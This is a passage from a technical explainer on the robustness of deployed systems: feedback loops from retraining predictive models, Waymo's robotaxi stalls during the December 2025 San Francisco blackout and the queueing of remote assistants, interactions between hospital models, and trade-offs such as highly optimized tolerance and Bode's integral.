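| *e* = 1.2 | 10 | 22 | 36.4 | 53.7 | 74.4 | grows without limit |

With *e* = 0.5, the prediction's distance from 20 halves each round. With *e* = 1.2, each round adds more than the last until something outside the formula stops the growth, such as the length of the video. A balancing loop, in which *e* is negative, can also be unstable. At −0.5 the prediction settles at about 6.7, but at −1.2 it swings between too high and too low, by more each time.

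Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

*ε* < *γ* / *β*

The three symbols have these meanings:

- *ε*, the sensitivity, limits how far the data move when the model changes. If two models' parameters differ by a distance of 1, their data distributions differ by at most *ε*. The distance between distributions is the least average distance by which one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
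- *γ*, the strong convexity, is the least curvature of the error as the parameters change. A small *γ* means that many models fit almost equally well, so a slight shift in the data can move the best one a long way.
- *β*, the smoothness, limits how fast the error's slope, taken with respect to the parameters, changes when a data point or a parameter changes.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*. For squared error in the video example, *γ* and *β* are both 2 and *ε* is the absolute value of *e*, so the distance shrinks with each round if *e* is between −1 and 1.

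Under similar assumptions, every stable model is within 2*Lε*/*γ* of every optimal one, where *L* limits how fast the error changes with the data. When *ε* is tiny, this guarantees that stable models are close to optimal ones. When *ε* is larger, the bound is loose enough to allow Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic's worst-case example, which also satisfies the convergence condition.

The theorem does not cover the hospital. Raising the prediction from 29.9 to 30.1 per cent switches on the alerts and lowers the harm rate by 20 percentage points, so no finite *ε* describes the response. No stable prediction exists either, because a prediction below 30 per cent leads to a harm rate of 40 per cent and any other prediction leads to a rate of 20 per cent. Economists showed in the 1950s that a self-confirming forecast always exists if the outcome responds to the forecast without jumps. Thresholds, which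 are common in medicine and education, create jumps. For instance, research on public schools in Wisconsin found that students' chance of graduating jumps at the predicted score below which schools offer extra help.

The theorem also excludes most neural networks because their error is not convex in their parameters, although Fybish and Susnjak cite later work that covers some of them under other assumptions. Perdomo and colleagues' simulation used real credit records but an invented rule for how borrowers respond. To apply the condition, a company has to estimate *ε* for its own users.

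### Stronger influence and outside change

In practice, the world also changes for reasons unrelated to the model. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, split the data into a share 1 − *α* that responds to the model and a share *α* that does not, though it may drift by itself. If *α* is always at least some minimum *α*₀, retraining keeps up as long as

*ε* < *γ* / ((1 − *α*₀)*β*)

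and the outside drift is slow. Under rapid drift, each new version fits conditions that have already passed. The two assumptions about the error function, strong convexity and smoothness, remain.

The feedback loop is weaker when the prediction doesn't affect some of the viewers. Suppose a quarter of a video's viewers arrive from other websites and watch for 10 minutes regardless of what the platform predicts. With *e* = 1.2, the rule becomes next = 10 + 0.9 × current. The prediction now converges, but to 100 minutes, ten times the watch time that the video's quality alone would produce. Engineers should therefore check both whether a loop converges and what value it converges to.

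If the model's influence exceeds Perdomo and colleagues' limit, even finding a stable model can be impractical. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem is then as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. No one knows an efficient general method for finding a Nash equilibrium, and most researchers doubt that such a method exists.

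Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, get around this result by randomising. An *online* algorithm updates the model after each new example. It has *no regret* if its total error exceeds that of the best single model, chosen in hindsight, by an amount that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Farina and Perdomo proved that if a company runs such an algorithm and then picks at random among all the versions of the model it produced, this random mixture is approximately stable. For example, if the excess error totals 100 after 10,000 rounds, no single model's average error would be more than 0.01 lower than the mixture's on the data that the mixture produces.

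The proof assumes nothing about how people respond to the model, so their responses can change abruptly at a threshold. It can do without such an assumption because a no-regret algorithm's guarantee already holds against an opponent who chooses each example after seeing the current model, and a reacting population can do no worse. The result also covers several learners that alter one another's data. It requires bounded errors and a no-regret algorithm for the problem. In the paper's applications, the second requirement means that the error function must be convex.

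One algorithm that qualifies for squared error retrains on all past data instead of only the latest batch. In the hospital, the predicted risk would then go 40, 30, 26.7, 30, 28, 30, 28.6 and so on, approaching 30 per cent. The alerts would keep switching on and off, because they stop whenever the estimate falls below 30. In the long run, patients get alerts in half of the years, and an average of 30 a year deteriorate. No fixed prediction would fit those records better, yet 10 more patients a year deteriorate than if the alerts had stayed on. Farina and Perdomo note that stable solutions can be far from optimal.

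Randomising among versions raises an ethical problem in medicine, since two patients with the same symptoms could get different care by chance. It also takes many deployments. In a follow-up, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), the same two researchers reduced the number of deployments to roughly *d* × log(1/*a*), where *d* is the number of parameters and *a* is the acceptable gap from perfect stability. They also proved that no method can do much better in the worst case when *a* is below 1/*d*.

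A model with 10 parameters and a gap of 0.001 would need about 69 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors, while the general guarantee for the earlier method would require about a million. A hospital that released a version every month would still need almost six years. A network with a million parameters would need millions of deployments, and the theorem wouldn't apply if the network's error were not convex. For one such error function, Farina and Perdomo showed that every mixture is far from stable. If the model's influence is weak enough to satisfy the 2020 condition, the company can replace the mixture with a single model whose parameters are the average of those in the mixture.

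*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) controls strong feedback by penalising large predictions during training. With a penalty of strength *δ*, the video rule becomes next = (10 + *e* × current) / (1 + *δ*). For *e* = 1.2 and *δ* = 1, the prediction settles at 12.5 minutes, although people actually watch for 25. The prediction for a video of twice the quality would settle at 25 minutes, so the model still ranks the better video higher.

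That ranking depends on prominence helping every video equally. If a better video, worth 11 minutes on quality alone, has an *e* of 0.5, its prediction settles at 7.3 minutes and it ranks below the worse one. Hardt's analysis allows such differences, but then guarantees only that the predictions converge.

Hardt also shows how to measure a loop's strength from three successive versions. Without a penalty, predictions of 10, 22 and 36.4 differ by 12 and then 14.4, and dividing the second difference by the first gives *e*, which is 1.2. Engineers can calculate this after two retrainings, long before the growth becomes obvious. The method assumes that the response follows the formula and that nothing else changes between versions.

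### Language models trained on their own output

Text from language models now ends up in the training data of later ones. Hardt treats this as the same kind of loop, with fresh human text taking the place of the video's quality. If each new version learns from 10 per cent fresh text and 90 per cent text from the previous version, the gap between the model's next-word probabilities and those in the fresh text shrinks by a tenth each round. After 22 rounds, about a tenth of the original gap remains.

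The share of fresh text can fall over time, but not too fast. Hardt proved that the gap closes completely only if the shares add up to infinity over all rounds. If the share halves each round, from 10 to 5 to 2.5 per cent and so on, the shares add up to only 20 per cent, and about four fifths of the gap never closes.

Keeping all the old data makes the gap close much more slowly. If each round adds one part fresh text and nine parts generated text to a growing pool, the gap shrinks roughly as the number of rounds to the power −0.1. Reducing it to a tenth would take on the order of 10 billion rounds, because each new batch is a smaller share of the pool than the last. This is a reason to label generated text and limit how much of it stays in the pool. But if the first model learned from good human text, the gap starts small, and keeping that text does no harm.

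These results assume unlimited data, perfect training and error-free fresh text. Under those assumptions, a model trained only on its own output never changes. But in experiments such models can degenerate, for instance by losing rare words and phrases, because each finite sample misses some of them. Hardt's conditions describe how fast fresh text corrects an error, but they don't account for the new errors that each round of sampling adds.

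### Freeze, retrain, adapt or hold out

A company can freeze its model, retrain it on a schedule, let it adapt continuously, or hold out some cases that the model does not influence. Over ten years, with 100 high-risk patients a year, the hospital's results would be:

| Choice | Patients who deteriorate in ten years |
|---|---|
| No model | 400 |
| Freeze the first model | 200 |
| Retrain each year on the latest year | 300 |
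| Retrain each year on all past data | 280 |
| Retrain each year, correcting for treatment | 200 |
| Hold out 10 patients a year and retrain on them | 220, if the alerts stay on |

Continuous adaptation would do about as badly as yearly retraining. A model that updated after every patient would stay near 30 per cent and send alerts for about half of patients.

Freezing the model does well here because nothing else changes. If better nursing lowered the untreated risk to 15 per cent, a frozen model would still predict 40 per cent, and staff would give needless treatment and perhaps learn to ignore the alerts. Freezing also does not stop harm that the first version already causes, such as the refusal of ECMO to transplant patients. However, a fixed version is easier to test and approve. Balcarcel and colleagues note that regulators' usual procedures for medical technology assume a fixed product,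 so a model that keeps learning also needs checks throughout its use.

Correcting for treatment means predicting what would happen to a patient under each possible treatment, which Balcarcel and colleagues call prediction under intervention. If 20 per cent of treated patients deteriorate and treatment halves the risk, their risk without treatment is 40 per cent, so the alerts should continue. The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect, ideally from a randomised trial. In ordinary records, a good treatment can look useless because doctors tend to treat the sickest patients first.

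Holding out cases gives direct evidence of the untreated risk, but withholding alerts from 10 patients a year causes an average of two extra deteriorations a year. Ten patients are also too few to distinguish a risk of 40 per cent from one of 20 per cent. Even holding out 100 patients over the decade would leave an uncertainty of about 10 percentage points either way, and it would harm 20 people. This is hard to justify once the hospital knows that the treatment works.

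The best time to hold out cases is before anyone knows whether the alerts help. A hospital group can introduce the alerts in randomly chosen hospitals first and compare their results with the others'. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend this, although it is expensive and can take years. The comparison gives an estimate of the treatment's effect, which the group can use to correct later training data without withholding more alerts. The choice is much easier for a video platform, because showing one viewer in a hundred an unranked list harms nobody.

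Fybish and Susnjak suggest rating both the strength of a model's influence and the seriousness of its consequences as low, medium or high. They don't test whether different teams would give the same ratings, but separating strength from seriousness is useful. If both ratings are low, scheduled retraining is usually enough. The video platform's model has strong influence but mild consequences, so the platform can retrain it often and keep a small held-out group.

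The hospital's alerts rate high on both. The hospital should keep each version of the model fixed between reviewed releases, record which patients were treated because of an alert, and correct for that treatment before retraining. Before each release, it should also list the patients for whom the new version would stop sending alerts, and check whether their risk has fallen or they did well because the old version's alerts led to treatment.

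## Tracing how other systems support or undermine the system

The loops in the hospital and on the video platform each ran through a single model, but most systems also rely on many other systems. A robotaxi needs traffic lights, a phone network, maps, a charging depot and people who can help when it gets stuck. Each of these may usually be dependable, but one event can disable several together, and many cars can need help from the same few people at once. Engineers trace dependencies to look for both problems.

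### How to trace dependencies

The work has five steps:

1. List everything the system relies on, including power, networks, people, maps and other models. Then list what those things rely on.
2. List everyone who relies on the system or has to work around it, such as passengers, bus drivers and ambulance crews.
3. For each thing the system relies on, write down how long the system can safely do without it and what the system does in the meantime.
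4. Name events that could affect several entries at once, and work out what each event would do to each entry.
5. For each resource that many users share, compare its capacity with the demand if they all need it together.

For a robotaxi company, part of the table from step 4 might look like this:

| | Blackout | Flood | Fireworks night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | Dark | Some dark | Working |
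| Charging depots | No power | Some cut off | Working, but traffic delays returning cars |
| Mobile network | Fails when backup batteries run down | Some masts fail | Overloaded |
| Remote assistants | Many more requests | Many more requests | Many more requests |
| Fire and ambulance crews | More calls | More calls | More calls |

The blackout column shows a *common-cause failure*, in which several parts fail at once for the same reason. The row for remote assistants shows a limited resource, because every event increases demand for them.

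In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith lists problems that emergency plans should cover, including lost communications, overwhelmed assistants and retrieval crews, roads blocked by robotaxis, and a public that has come to depend on them.

Duplicates do not protect against every failure, though people often assume they do. Waymo runs remote-assistance centres in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and if one fails, the others take over its work. This helps if a centre catches fire, but not if the cars send more requests than all four centres can answer. Another mistake is to skip step 2 and list only what the cars need, which leaves out how a stopped car affects a fire engine.

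### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's robotaxis began stopping in traffic lanes and in the middle of intersections. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reported that Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, at a January conference with the California Public Utilities Commission. Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) disclosed the main figures in a filing with the commission.

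Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself.

The figure of 1,593 counts stops rather than cars, and each car stopped about twice on average. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which is nearly twice the number in the area. The figure also includes stops caused by congestion or other drivers, so it overstates the effect of the dark traffic lights. It doesn't measure how long the cars blocked the road, because a two-minute stop and an hour-long stop each count once.

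The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing on behalf of its transport, emergency, fire and police departments. The two filings, with the utility's times from KTVU's *San Francisco power outage*, give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Some traffic lights are already dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
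| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 4 p.m. | The outage peaks when the utility cuts power to protect firefighters |
| About 5 p.m. | The cars' requests for help rise far above the usual number |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car stops it on the way |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew on Grant Avenue, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
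| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about the cars |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, and the city's filing doesn't include the patient's outcome. At the substation, firefighters had to move the Waymo car to make room for more crews. This happened more than two hours before the requests surged, so a shortage of assistants can't explain every blockage.

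The city identified 42 incidents involving robotaxis between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo car blocked a bus or other transit vehicle, and one of the blocked transit vehicles was 41 minutes late. SFMTA considers these numbers too low because staff put emergency work before record-keeping, but it also acknowledges that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

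About 64 stops ended with someone retrieving the car. Waymo told KQED that its own crews or tow trucks had done this 62 times and first responders twice. The city's records show that first responders moved a car in at least four incidents.

Emergency dispatchers also depended on Waymo. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Meanwhile, the dispatch centre was handling about 40 per cent more emergency calls than on an average day. Waymo had had a warning six months earlier, on 8 June, when dispatchers called the hotline five times during another emergency without getting an effective response.

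### Why the cars waited

Waymo programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a car may also ask a remote assistant to confirm that it can cross. In one day during a power outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited at the lights for an answer. Waymo says it introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment and had not yet adapted them to its current scale.

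Koopman, the critic of Waymo's quick fixes, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" more than a software failure. Koopman thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as cars started having trouble, and warned that an earthquake could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads. But the software also contributed to the problem, because it let a car wait for an answer where waiting was dangerous.

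Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants may have needed to free them in a particular order, which is hard if the software handles each car separately. Smith also suspects that robotaxi companies generally prioritize requests poorly, which can make delays much worse than a staff shortage alone would. Waymo has not published enough about its queue to show whether this happened.

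### How a small change overloads the assistants

A simple queue shows how waits can appear suddenly. Suppose 70 assistants serve 800 cars, and each request takes an assistant half a minute. Let *N* be the number of cars, *c* the number of assistants, *S* the minutes per request, *D* the minutes a car drives between requests, and *W* the average wait in minutes before an assistant responds.

Each car repeats a cycle of driving, waiting and getting help, which takes *D* + *W* + *S* minutes. Together the cars therefore make *N* / (*D* + *W* + *S*) requests a minute. The assistants can answer at most *c* / *S*, or 140 a minute. When all of them are busy, the two rates are equal:

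*N* / (*D* + *W* + *S*) = *c* / *S*

Solving for the wait gives

*W* = *N* × *S* / *c* − *S* − *D*

With these numbers, *W* is 5.2 − *D*. If the result is negative, the assistants can keep up and there is almost no wait.

| Minutes of driving between requests | Requests a minute | Busy assistants | Average wait | Cars waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 39 | 20 | almost none | almost none |
| 6 | 123 | 62 | almost none | about 1 |
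| 4 | 140 | 70 | 1.2 minutes | 170 |
| 2 | 140 | 70 | 3.2 minutes | 450 |

The number of requests triples between the first two rows, but nobody waits. After that, slightly more demand leaves hundreds of cars stopped. If all 800 cars suddenly start asking every 2 minutes, they send 400 requests in the first minute and get 140 answers, and the backlog nears its full size within ten minutes. A company that watches only waiting times will therefore notice the problem too late, so it should watch how many assistants are busy.

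The same arithmetic shows why a cautious rule can work for years and then fail. With 80 cars each requesting help every 2 minutes, only 16 assistants would be busy.

In a letter of 17 February 2026, Waymo wrote that approximately 70 of its assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The company must employ far more than 70 to keep that many on duty around the clock, though KQED reported 70 as the number employed. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) adds that the 70 include the team that coordinates with emergency responders, and that they serve a fleet of 3,000 vehicles.

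The example is therefore optimistic in assigning 70 assistants to 800 cars. It is pessimistic in another way, because Waymo says its cars usually resolve their own questions before an assistant answers. The February figure may also differ from the number on duty in December. Nobody outside the companies can replace the other numbers with real ones. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that his staff asked seven companies how often their assistants intervene and that all seven refused to answer.

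### Which remedies would help

The formula can also compare remedies. Starting from 800 cars that ask every 2 minutes:

| Change | Average wait |
|---|---|
| None | 3.2 minutes |
| Twice as many assistants | 0.4 minutes |
| Half as many cars | 0.4 minutes |
| Each car asks a third as often (every 6 minutes) | almost none |
| Each request takes twice as long | 8.4 minutes |

The last row matters because stalled cars cause congestion, which makes situations harder for an assistant to judge and probably makes cars request help more often. This is a reinforcing loop, so an early response helps more than a late one.

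Waymo's main remedy is to reduce its cars' requests for help. The company can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there no longer need to ask at dark traffic lights, according to a Waymo director in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). This is probably the most effective option for a blackout, but it creates a new dependency on the network, because a car that has lost its connection can't receive the message.

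Waymo also added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. An alert based on the number of dark lights could come earlier. On 20 December, Waymo detected some dark lights five hours before the requests surged.

Waymo says it can also bring in more assistants during an emergency. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives did not say how many and, according to SFCTA, declined to give the ratio of assistants to cars. Zoox, another robotaxi company, wrote in its letter to Senator Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and, if needed, brings in more of them, moves requests to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. Cutting the fleet works best before cars get stuck. The city's reports peaked after Waymo had suspended its service, perhaps because the cars still had to cross dark intersections to reach a parking place or depot.

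The first responders' hotline needs a different remedy, which is staff who do nothing else. The dispatchers' 31 calls took 156 minutes over five hours, including any time on hold, so they would have kept one person busy for at most about half the period. A few dedicated staff could have answered most of them immediately. Since July 2026, a California law has required robotaxi companies to let first responders reach a human within 30 seconds. *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026) reports that another bill, which would set standards for remote operators and for technicians who attend incidents in person, was awaiting a vote in the state Assembly in August.

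Fixing one trigger leaves others, as with Waymo's recalls over closed lanes. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In November, several got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams, and Waymo paused its service in the city again (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Marking a blackout on the map would not have prevented either problem. The city wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with the size of a fleet, and to let public agencies test them in exercises. That would address more causes if the exercises include enough simultaneous requests to overload the assistants.

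### Models that change one another's data

Two models can depend on each other even if they exchange no data. Suppose 100 patients a year come to a hospital with early signs of kidney injury, and 30 of them would die without prompt treatment. A kidney model alerts staff, who treat these patients early, and 15 die. The hospital then trains a second model on the new records to predict deaths, and this model estimates such patients' risk at 15 per cent.

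This prediction is right only while the kidney model keeps running and staff keep responding to it. If the hospital switches the kidney model off, 30 patients die and the second model underestimates their risk by half. A diagram of the hospital's software would show no link between the two models, because the kidney model affects the second model's accuracy through its effect on patients.

In 2023, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated such effects using 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how well treatment worked and how often clinicians followed the models' advice. They set each mortality model to catch 90 per cent of the patients who died, then measured its *specificity*, the share of survivors for whom it correctly raised no alarm. The results were:

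| Scenario | Effect |
|---|---|
| The hospital retrains a mortality model once after using it | Specificity falls by 9 to 39 per cent |
| The hospital builds a mortality model after introducing a kidney-injury model | Specificity falls by 8 to 15 per cent |
| The hospital uses both models at the same time | Each lowers the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 per cent |

If 900 of 1,000 patients survive, a drop in specificity from 80 to 70 per cent raises false alarms from 180 to 270.

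In the third scenario, both models make predictions at 8 a.m., and the mortality prediction becomes out of date when the kidney alert leads to treatment at 9. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* explains that the hospital would need fresh data for a new prediction, which can be expensive or impractical to collect.

Vaid and colleagues found no model-updating method that worked in every case, and concluded that hospitals may have to record when staff use a model. Their figures depend on assumed rates of treatment success and adherence, which hospitals rarely know in advance. The simulation also covered only yes-or-no predictions from tables of data. It shows that the effect can be large, but doesn't establish its size in a real hospital.

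A later paper, *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, describes such a case in Scotland. Researchers built a new model of patients' risk of emergency admission while family doctors could already see the old model's scores. If the doctors acted on those scores and prevented some admissions, the new model's training data would make these patients look safer than they were. *Validation is not enough* followed four clinical AI systems for 18 to 24 months and found that their behaviour changed although the models did not. This is a reason to keep monitoring an unchanged model, but the study does not isolate the effect of one model on another.

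*Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) points out that hospital data may not show whether anyone used a model for a particular patient, and that even a record of use doesn't show how the clinician responded. The paper distinguishes between the use of the model, the clinician's decision and the treatment the patient receives. A hospital needs to record all three to correct for treatment before retraining the model.

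Different models can also need the same staff. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* evaluates models that predict readmission by what happens when a clinician can see only a limited number of patients a day. Models used by the same team share that limit. If a team can see 20 patients a day, a sepsis model that flags 15 and a kidney model that flags 15 others will each look manageable in its own trial, but together they will leave 10 patients unseen. Like the robotaxi company, the hospital has to add up the demand on the people who respond.

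### When one system makes another more robust

Help from another system improves robustness if these conditions hold:

- The helper still works when the other system is in trouble. A depot is no refuge from a blackout that also cuts its own power.
- The helper has enough capacity when everyone needs it at once.
- Help arrives before waiting becomes dangerous. A car parked at the kerb can wait an hour, but one in the middle of an intersection can't. Smith wants the industry's definition of a "minimal risk condition" to set a minimum level of safety, so that stopping in a traffic lane would not automatically qualify.
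- The helper's advice is better than the system's own judgement in the cases where it asks. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.
- Someone records the help, so that engineers can estimate how the system would do without it.

San Francisco's "avoid the area" messages could meet most of these conditions. The city sent one to robotaxi companies at 5:32 p.m. on 20 December, when it dispatched firefighters to the fire near Grant Avenue, and another at 5:37. The first crew arrived at 5:36, but a Waymo car blocked a later crew. At the March hearing, the fire and emergency departments recommended connecting these messages directly to Waymo's software. KQED reported that Waymo's representative could not commit to this.

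With a direct connection, cars near the fire would have had about four minutes to leave before the first crew arrived, and no assistant would have had to answer a request. The connection would still depend on the mobile network, so a car that loses its signal also needs a way to clear the road by itself.

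## Checking what a gain in robustness costs elsewhere

A change that makes a system more robust to one disturbance can make it less robust to another. The update team's higher threshold reduced needless braking but delayed the detection of pedestrians on unlit roads. Waymo's blackout setting reduces the work of its remote assistants but makes the cars depend more on the network. Research on optimised systems, feedback control and evolution describes three ways this happens, but each result depends on conditions that many learned systems don't meet.

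### Tuning a system to expected disturbances

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle study a model forest on a square grid, where each cell either holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one cell, and if there is a tree there, the fire burns it and every tree connected to it. A planner wants as many trees as possible to survive. Empty cells act as firebreaks, but each one takes the place of a tree, so the best plans put many firebreaks where sparks are common and few where they are rare. On a 32 by 32 grid, such plans can leave trees on more than 90 per cent of the cells after an average spark.

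These forests have new weaknesses. A single tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire through. If sparks start to land evenly across the forest, large fires become more common than small ones, because the big unbroken blocks of trees stand where sparks used to be rare. Carlson and Doyle use the term *highly optimized tolerance* for systems like this, which perform very well under the disturbances they were built for but are extremely sensitive to design flaws and unexpected disturbances.

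Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, reduce the idea to dividing a fixed budget. Suppose a robotaxi company has one unit of engineering effort to divide between closed lanes, which cause 90 per cent of its serious incidents, and floods, which cause the other 10 per cent. The average loss from an incident is 1 divided by the effort spent on its cause. If closed lanes get a share *r* of the effort, the expected loss per incident is

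0.9 / *r* + 0.1 / (1 − *r*)

At the best split, moving a little effort either way no longer helps, which means that 0.9 / *r*² = 0.1 / (1 − *r*)². Taking square roots gives *r* / (1 − *r*) = 3, so closed lanes should get 0.75 and floods 0.25. The table compares this split with two others:

| Effort on closed lanes and on floods | Loss if closed lanes cause 90% of incidents | Loss if floods cause 90% |
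|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| 0.65 and 0.35 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If a wet winter reverses the probabilities, the tuned company loses almost twice as much as one that divided its effort evenly. The tuned split is better only while closed lanes cause more than 75 per cent of incidents. The middle row is an example of what Carlson and Doyle describe as backing off from the peak. It adds about 4 per cent to the loss in normal conditions and cuts the loss in the wet winter by 27 per cent.

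If nobody lists a disturbance, no effort goes toward it, and the formula gives an infinite loss. Engineers can't determine which disturbances to list from this formula or from the law of requisite variety.

The calculation assumes a fixed budget, known probabilities and effort that protects against only one disturbance at a time. The last assumption often fails for learned systems. Driving more slowly, for example, reduces the harm from both closed lanes and floods. Carlson and Doyle also stress that their forest does not represent any real system. The model fits best where people divide something scarce, such as labelled images, hours of testing or assistants on duty.

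### Bode's integral

Feedback can reduce the effect of some disturbances and increase the effect of others. Suppose a controller holds a delivery drone over its landing pad in gusty wind. Let *ω* be the frequency of the gusts in radians per second, so that one cycle takes 2π/*ω* seconds. The *sensitivity* |*S*(*ω*)| is the drone's drift with the controller on, divided by its drift with the controller off. The controller reduces the drift when this ratio is below 1 and increases it when the ratio is above 1, typically because the wind has changed by the time the correction takes effect.

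The engineer Hendrik Bode proved that, under certain conditions,

∫ ln |*S*(*ω*)| d*ω* = 0, taken over all frequencies from zero to infinity.

The logarithm is negative where the controller helps and positive where it makes things worse, so the two areas must cancel. Control engineers call this the *waterbed effect*, because pushing down on one part of a waterbed raises another.

*Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) gives the conditions. The system must be linear, so that doubling an input doubles the response, its behaviour must not change over time, and it must be stable with the controller on. The *loop gain* *L*(*s*), which describes how the controller and drone together respond to an error, must be a ratio of two polynomials. The roots of the denominator are its *poles* and those of the numerator are its *zeros*. *L*(*s*) must have at least two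 more poles than zeros, so that the response shrinks quickly as changes get faster. It must also have no unstable poles, which would make errors grow exponentially without control.

The loop gain *L*(*s*) = *K* / (*s*(*s* + 1)) meets these conditions, where *K* is the controller's strength. Since *S* = 1 / (1 + *L*), the sensitivity satisfies

|*S*(*ω*)|² = *ω*²(*ω*² + 1) / ((*K* − *ω*²)² + *ω*²)

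| Time for one cycle of gusts | Sensitivity with *K* = 1 | Sensitivity with *K* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 63 seconds | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 5.2 seconds | 1.47 | 0.66 |
| 3.0 seconds | 1.22 | 2.28 |
| 0.6 seconds | 1.01 | 1.04 |

With *K* = 1, the controller cuts the drift from minute-long gusts to a tenth but increases the drift from five-second gusts by almost half. An engineer might fix the problem with five-second gusts by quadrupling the controller's strength, but three-second gusts would then cause more than twice the drift they would with no controller. If the engineer tests only the gusts in the first two rows, the change looks like a pure improvement.

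The balance changes under other conditions. If the loop has unstable poles, the integral equals π times the sum of their real parts, so the amplification must outweigh the suppression. If the loop has only one more pole than zeros, the suppression can outweigh the amplification, as with *L*(*s*) = (*s* + 1) / *s*², for which the integral is −π/2. In principle, an engineer can also spread the amplification thinly over very high frequencies, but Emami-Naeini and de Roover note that this is rarely practical because the controller would have to respond extremely fast.

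The theorem is useful for the conventional steering and braking loops around a learned model, to the extent that they are close to linear. But a neural network that flies a drone is not linear, and an image classifier may not be in a feedback loop. For most learned systems, the waterbed effect is therefore only an analogy. It is a reason to check whether a gain in robustness has made something else worse, but it doesn't prove that it has.

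### Do learned models trade one shift for another?

The largest body of evidence suggests that they often don't. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, compared 26 methods using more than 100,000 image models. They studied three kinds of shift:

- A *spurious correlation* is a link that holds in the training data but not in use, as when most of the squares in training are red.
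- In *low data drift*, something rare in training becomes common in use.
- In *unseen data shift*, something appears in use that was absent from training.

Methods that improved accuracy under one kind of shift tended to improve it under the others, even when designed for only one. This is good evidence against a general waterbed effect in learned models.

The size of the gain depended on the data, though. One method, which randomly changes the training images, raised average accuracy from 62 to 71 per cent on five datasets in which the researchers controlled the shifts. On three real-world datasets, it didn't help a model trained from scratch, which scored 52 per cent with the method and 54 without. But a model already trained on a large general collection of images improved from 62 to 68 per cent. Jeon and colleagues also found that several shifts at once are usually harder to handle than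 one.

Results for controllers trained by reinforcement learning are less encouraging. *RobustRLlib* (2026) compares 14 robust methods and two standard ones under 44 kinds and degrees of disturbance. One method did best when the physics or the delay before an action changed, and another when the observations or actions were disturbed. Methods did not reliably do best under the kind of disturbance they target, and even the strongest did poorly under combined disturbances. An engineer choosing between these methods faces a trade-off, but the comparison doesn't establish that improving a controller against one disturbance makes it worse against another.

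The best-studied conflict is between resisting attacks and coping with distribution shift. *Adversarial training*, in which engineers train a model on images containing small changes calculated to mislead it, can make the model rely more on spurious features. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) analyses when this happens.

Consider a classifier that separates waterbirds from land birds. In 95 per cent of the training photos, waterbirds appear over water and land birds over land. Suppose a classifier that looks only at the bird is right 84 per cent of the time on any background, and that the background is as easy to recognise as the bird. By Wang and colleagues' formula, a classifier that gives bird and background equal weight has these accuracies:

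| | Bird only | Bird and background |
|---|---|---|
| Usual background | 84% | 92% |
| Unusual background | 84% | 50% |
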